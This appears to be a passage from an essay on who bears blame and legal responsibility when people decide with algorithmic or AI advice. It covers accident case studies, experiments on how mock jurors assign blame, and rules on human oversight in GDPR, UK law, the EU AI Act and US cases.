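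One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Later inquiries described the control room's flaws and a management that had put off repairs, but the initial explanation persisted.

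Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and began to fall, and its wings met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American aviation rules make the pilot "the final authority" over the aircraft. Elish observes that pilots have remained responsible even though automation has taken over much of the control.

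Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame was out of proportion to their control. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, which can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Operators may be most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

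Matthias's argument helps explain Elish's cases. If nobody clearly meets the conditions for blame but the public still wants someone to answer, the person whose name is on the decision is the easiest to identify. Doctors seem to expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines a colleague who trusts a program and loses a patient to suicide, and concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

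### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what must be true for the person in charge to deserve the responsibility. They write mainly about autonomous weapons but intend the account to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they did. One example of a failure is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A bail program fails in a similar way if it counts a missed court date against a man who was in hospital that day.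 The court as a whole can still meet the condition, provided the judge learns that he was in hospital and changes her decision because of it.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who was in a position to answer for it. That person need not have met the conditions for responsibility at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Likewise, a pilot should check before take-off that the plane's systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he could not reasonably have discovered a fault, responsibility moves back to the designers, inspectors or mechanics. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

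The account doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. Those who proposed the account acknowledge that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. An institution could also satisfy the tracing requirement on paper by naming an official as the responsible person. That official would be a moral crumple zone if they lacked the knowledge or the time to do the job.

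### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how these ideas apply to hard cases. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that identifies the Tornado as friendly was apparently not working. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

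The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the first accident found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad.

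The crew had control, in that they could have held fire. They lacked knowledge, and had little chance of getting it in a minute from the screen that was misleading them. Looking harder would probably not have saved the Tornado, but waiting likely would have, since the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. If a real missile had been coming, though, waiting could have killed the crew. The counterfactual shows that their decision to fire affected the outcome, but not whether the decision was wrong.

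Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't apply here, since the Patriot followed rules that people had written. Even so, no one person had both the knowledge and the control. The crew could stop the launch but didn't know the classification was wrong, and the people who wrote the broad criteria could have foreseen such errors but weren't there to stop one. If this is a responsibility gap, then such gaps can arise without a machine that learns.

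On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, tracking failed because the system responded to a missile-like flight path and not to whether the object was hostile. Tracing leads to the people who set the criteria, planned the training and deployed a battery without its own communications equipment, rather than to the crew. This is more convincing than saying that nobody was responsible, though it divides responsibility among so many people that it may be hard to blame any one of them severely. It also distinguishes the two accidents, because by 2 April commanders had known for ten days that a Patriot could mistake a friendly plane for a missile, so they had less excuse for the second.

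### Whom mock jurors blame

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the study's checks. Each read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

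In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the doctor gave, and a higher rating means less blame.

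| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

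(The paper gives the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, a doctor who gave a dose the AI had advised scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, even though the harm was the same. This difference was the same for the standard and unusual doses. By 2023 it had shrunk to 0.42 points among Americans, again for both doses. The overall pattern survived, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but following the AI gave only about a third as much protection. The two surveys differed in details such as the exact question, so attitudes to AI may not fully explain the drop. Among the German public, the protection was small for the standard dose and close to zero for the unusual one.

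The problem is starker for radiologists when an AI finds something they miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
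|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. Participants blamed him only slightly less when an AI also missed it, unless they learned how often such a system is wrong, and they blamed him much more when the AI found it. Some of that extra blame is fair, because a radiologist who has seen a warning knows more than one who hasn't. But the value of a warning depends on how often the program raises false alarms. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right, and says that those who learn about its errors have more sympathy for doctors who contradict it.

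A follow-up by the same team changed only how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read that an AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had rejected the warning. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, and 52.9% when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. This is odd, because the second radiologist missed the bleed twice. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. They may be right, but in the heart-sound experiment judging first did not make doctors more accurate. A hospital that adopted double reading could therefore protect its radiologists from lawsuits without making its patients safer.

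People who follow advice still get most of the blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an adviser and a person who had followed the advice, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and lower numbers put more on the person. When the advice was selfish, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. Participants punished the person no less for following a human than for following an AI.

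All these participants read short descriptions of invented cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case together, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way advice shifts blame than of how often a doctor would lose in court.

### How expected blame changes decisions

Doctors can start protecting themselves without knowing exact odds. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

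A little algebra shows what such worry can do. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, and let b be the extra cost, to the person who decides, of being wrong after going against the advice. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong. Following it has an expected cost of qL. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − q)(L + b), because the override is a mistake whenever the advice was right. Overriding is the cheaper choice for her only if

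q > (L + b) / (2L + b)

| Extra cost of being wrong against the advice (L = 1) | How likely the advice must be to be wrong before she overrides it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |

Suppose b is 3 and a doctor correctly thinks that the advice is 70% likely to be wrong, but follows it anyway. Over 100 such cases she makes 70 mistakes, whereas she would have made 30 by overriding the advice. She hasn't misunderstood the advice or put too much trust in it, so training her to judge the program better would not help.

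McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study a more general model, which gives the formula above when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A judge who counts a needless detention as 1 and a missed court date as 3 would jail anyone whose risk is above 25%. If a missed court date counts for 6 more when she has released the person against a recommendation to detain, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. She would then jail a man with a 20% risk because of the recommendation, even if she learned nothing from it. Albright's finding that Kentucky judges became more lenient when a recommendation favoured leniency fits the same model, with the extra blame attached to wrongly detaining someone instead of wrongly releasing them.

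McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, and that a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss. A doctor might then regret a mistake made by overriding a recommendation more than one made by following it, even if nobody else ever found out.

They propose that the program give the recommendation that is harder to go against less often, or make no recommendation when it is unsure. Suppose a program would jail 100 borderline defendants and is wrong in 45 of those cases. The judge can use what she hears in court to divide the defendants into 50 for whom the advice is 70% likely to be wrong and 50 for whom it is 20% likely to be wrong. If b is 3, she follows the recommendation every time and makes 45 mistakes. If the program makes no recommendation and her estimates stay about the same, she releases the first 50 and jails the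 rest, and makes 15 + 10 = 25 mistakes. Withholding the advice loses little information here because the advice was barely better than a coin toss. When the program is usually right, withholding its advice would lose useful information.

In the model, the decision-maker estimates the chances correctly, which most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study apparently did not. Suppose a judge believes the advice is 70% likely to be wrong when the true figure is 40%. Without fear of blame, she overrides it and makes 60 mistakes in 100 cases. If b is 3, she follows it and makes 40. Fear of blame can therefore correct for overconfidence, but it does so by discouraging every override, including those of the minority of judges who had good reasons.

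## What the law requires of the person who signs

A doctor who follows advice she thinks is wrong may be afraid of a lawsuit. Outside medicine, the law puts most duties on organisations and few on the person who signs. A bank, employer or government department must show that its decisions were lawful. The signature is important mainly because it can change which rules apply. One set covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so it matters how much a person must do before the decision counts as hers.

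### A token review

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

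An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result.

Rijo reports that 2017 guidelines from European regulators require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Without that requirement, a company could avoid these rules by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision.

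Uber's case was easier because there was no human reviewer to assess. The Dutch regulator fined the company €825 million in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could close a driver's account permanently. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained. The regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed such decisions first. Uber has appealed, as Rijo reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

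### A score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA to explain. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

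In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence (CJEU, 2023). It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the bank's refusal alone had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank usually doesn't know how the score works and the scoring company, which does know, would have had no duty to tell her.

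A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22 if the score effectively settles the matter. It is harder to tell when the score does settle it. Suppose two officers each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first never opens a file, while the second studies each file before looking at the score and agrees with it because it is usually right. Their refusal rates are the same, but only the first is plainly drawing strongly on the score.

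The bank could tell them apart if its officers wrote down their own view of each application before seeing the score. It could then count how often the score changed their minds. The GDPR gives the bank a reason to keep such records, because an organisation that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles.

### The explanation owed

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The same court considered what this means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

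According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could make sense of it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed. Often, any of several changes would have led to a different result, so a company that wanted to avoid an argument could mention only the one that is hardest to dispute.

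A company can no longer refuse a customer an explanation just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

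Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

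The law now restricts decisions that count as automated less tightly. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

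Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has examined how employers apply the test when they hire. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* focuses on whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers said their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO found evidence that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

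In one ICO case study, software rates candidates green, amber or red. A manager studies the greens and some of the ambers, but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to make them. One hiring round can therefore include human decisions about the successful candidates and automated decisions about the rest.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants are rated red and a fair reading of each application takes five minutes. Reading them all would take about 58 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. The ICO lets employers either do the work or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Applicants are worst off when an employer believes the manager's click is enough and so does neither.

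The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, a review that someone can request after an automated decision. A person who steps in afterwards therefore doesn't count as the human involved. According to the ICO, neither do the people who chose the software's criteria, because they chose them long before anyone applied.

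Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass* reports that, under the regulator's draft guidance, the reviewer must also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations defining which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval.

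The Data (Use and Access) Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside that definition even if an officer could step in but never did. The ICO would call the same arrangement at an ordinary employer rubber-stamping.

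### When an official does decide

If a caseworker's involvement is meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, but public law still does. In England, people can ask a court to review an official decision that affects them. The court mainly examines how the official reached the decision, not whether it was the best one available. If the court finds a legal error, it can cancel the decision and make the authority decide again, but the official usually pays nothing.

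Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing rules that could apply to officials who rely too heavily on a machine. When they wrote, courts had not yet applied these rules to such reliance.

One requirement is the duty of inquiry, which comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessors' plan for comprehensive schools. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled the order unlawful. It held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. An official who accepts a score without learning the facts of the case may breach this duty.

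The rule against fettering discretion requires an official who has a choice to actually make it. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because he had in effect handed the decision to a colleague. A caseworker who always follows software's recommendations has arguably handed over her decisions in the same way.

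Officials must also consider everything the law makes relevant. An official who considers only a score can break this rule even if the score is accurate.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

A dispute over asylum claims in Britain shows how these rules might apply to a tool that makes no recommendations. The Home Office, which decides the claims, uses one AI program to summarise what applicants say in interviews and another to search its information about the countries they fled. In February 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson signed a legal opinion on both programs, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*.

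In a pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. The Home Office has not explained how it measured accuracy, so the figure could include both trivial errors and the omission of a fact on which a claim depends. The summaries don't refer back to passages in the interview, which makes them hard to check. Applicants don't see the summaries and apparently don't know they exist.

Based on what is publicly known, the barristers do not think caseworkers are fettering their discretion, because the programs only assist them. They see more risk in what caseworkers may fail to read. The law requires the person deciding to consider all the material evidence, and in the barristers' view it isn't enough for a program to have processed it. If an applicant describes a beating and the caseworker reads only a summary that omits it, she has not considered that evidence.

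A caseworker who reads the whole interview as well as the summary avoids this problem, but she loses much of the time the summary was meant to save. Links from each statement in the summary to the interview would help her check those statements, but not find what the summary left out.

The applicant is much better placed to notice that. The opinion argues that fairness entitles applicants to know about the program and see its output. This safeguard would take little effort to provide, although some applicants would need a translation and legal help to use it.

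According to the opinion, the duty of inquiry also applies to the Home Office when it adopts such programs. The department should measure how often the programs are wrong, whether they make decisions worse, whether they disadvantage particular groups, and whether something other than AI would work as well. A caseworker can't do any of this alone, so it makes sense to put the duty on the department.

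A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is not a ruling. The barristers had only public information, so the Home Office may have done tests or given instructions that they didn't know about. But they identified a gap in how data-protection law treats automated decisions. A caseworker who thinks hard about a machine's misleading summary is meaningfully involved in the decision, but the summary can still cause her to get it wrong.

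The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the present law "patchy and confused". It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

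### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the developers and users of AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to systems classed as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and asylum.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it |
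| 26 | The deployer, which uses it | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| 86 | The deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support is more promising. Overworked officials, like some of the Spanish police who use VioGén, need time as well as training, and their employers can give them that time.

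The Act gives the overseer few duties. If she has no time to review cases properly, the deployer has arguably failed to support her, and if the screen doesn't show what she needs to know, the provider may be at fault. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracing responsibility back to whoever put the person in that position.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. If a caseworker refuses someone a benefit, that person could ask what part the software played. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

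High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs can record what the system produced and when, but they may not record whether the overseer read the file or why she agreed. A deployer that wants to prove its oversight is real will therefore need to record more than the Act requires.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

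### Judges, doctors and insurers in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22. The best-known ruling on a judge's use of a risk score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

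The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Any report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge about its limits, including that it describes groups of offenders rather than the individual. Judges may still use a score for other purposes, such as deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community.

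The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody else can check this counterfactual about the judge's own mind. The judge may well have been right, but most of the analysts who worked with an opinionated AI agent also gave reasons that could stand on their own, and those reasons came from the agent. Requiring independent reasons therefore ensures that the sentence has a justification, but not that the score had no influence.

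Doctors face more legal risk because patients can sue them personally. A doctor is generally negligent if her care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided and this injured the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, applies this rule to doctors who have an AI's advice.

A doctor may have to choose between a standard dose of a drug and an unusual one. If the AI correctly recommends the unusual dose and she gives the standard one, the patient may do worse, but the doctor is probably not liable because she provided the usual care. She is probably liable if she follows the AI's recommendation of an unusual dose and it is wrong. The legally safe course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which means ignoring its advice in the cases where it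 might improve on ordinary practice.

This could change, because once most competent doctors use a program for some task, ignoring it may become negligent. Even now, juries may not apply the rule strictly, since mock jurors tended to be more lenient toward doctors who had followed an AI's advice.

Insurers also use such programs, and one is being sued over whether its decisions were made by people, as it had promised. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for care, and pressed employees to keep stays close to the prediction. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

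In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can examine whether the company did what it said. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

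The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and at least 18 would succeed. This is strong evidence about those 18 denials but weak evidence about the 9,980 that weren't appealed, because patients with the clearest cases are probably more likely to appeal.

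Rijo reports that a more general rule takes effect in California on 1 January 2027. The state's privacy regulations will then impose duties on businesses that use automated technology to replace, or nearly replace, people in making certain decisions. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

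### Whether a human overseer protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind from around the world. He argued that they wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people rarely catch an algorithm's errors reliably and often override it when they shouldn't.

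Green argues that such policies can therefore do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful program can point to the official who will check it, and critics may drop their objections even though the check doesn't work. If the program then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The law thus helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

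The evidence is too mixed for this argument to rule out human oversight everywhere. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County tended to resist scores that were wrong, and a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. But these results fit Green's proposal, because they show that oversight works in some settings and fails in others, and an agency can find out whether its own oversight works only by testing it.

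Defenders of human oversight can reply that it is meant to give the affected person a named official to challenge, as well as to catch errors. The official can be made to give reasons, hear the other side and reconsider, which the Uber drivers could not demand of the software that suspended them. This matters even if the official is no more accurate than the program, because a person who loses her job or benefits has an interest in both being heard and getting the right result.

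The reply is convincing only if the official can change the outcome, which the ICO's test requires, but she need not be the one who takes the blame. The woman in the SCHUFA case challenged a company, and the asylum opinion is directed at a department. The inquiry the barristers want from the Home Office is much like the first half of Green's proposal, but a court could enforce it without new law.

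A right to challenge a decision also protects only those who use it. If 0.2% of patients appeal, even a perfect appeals process leaves almost every wrongful denial in place. Testing the program before the insurer adopts it could prevent many of them.
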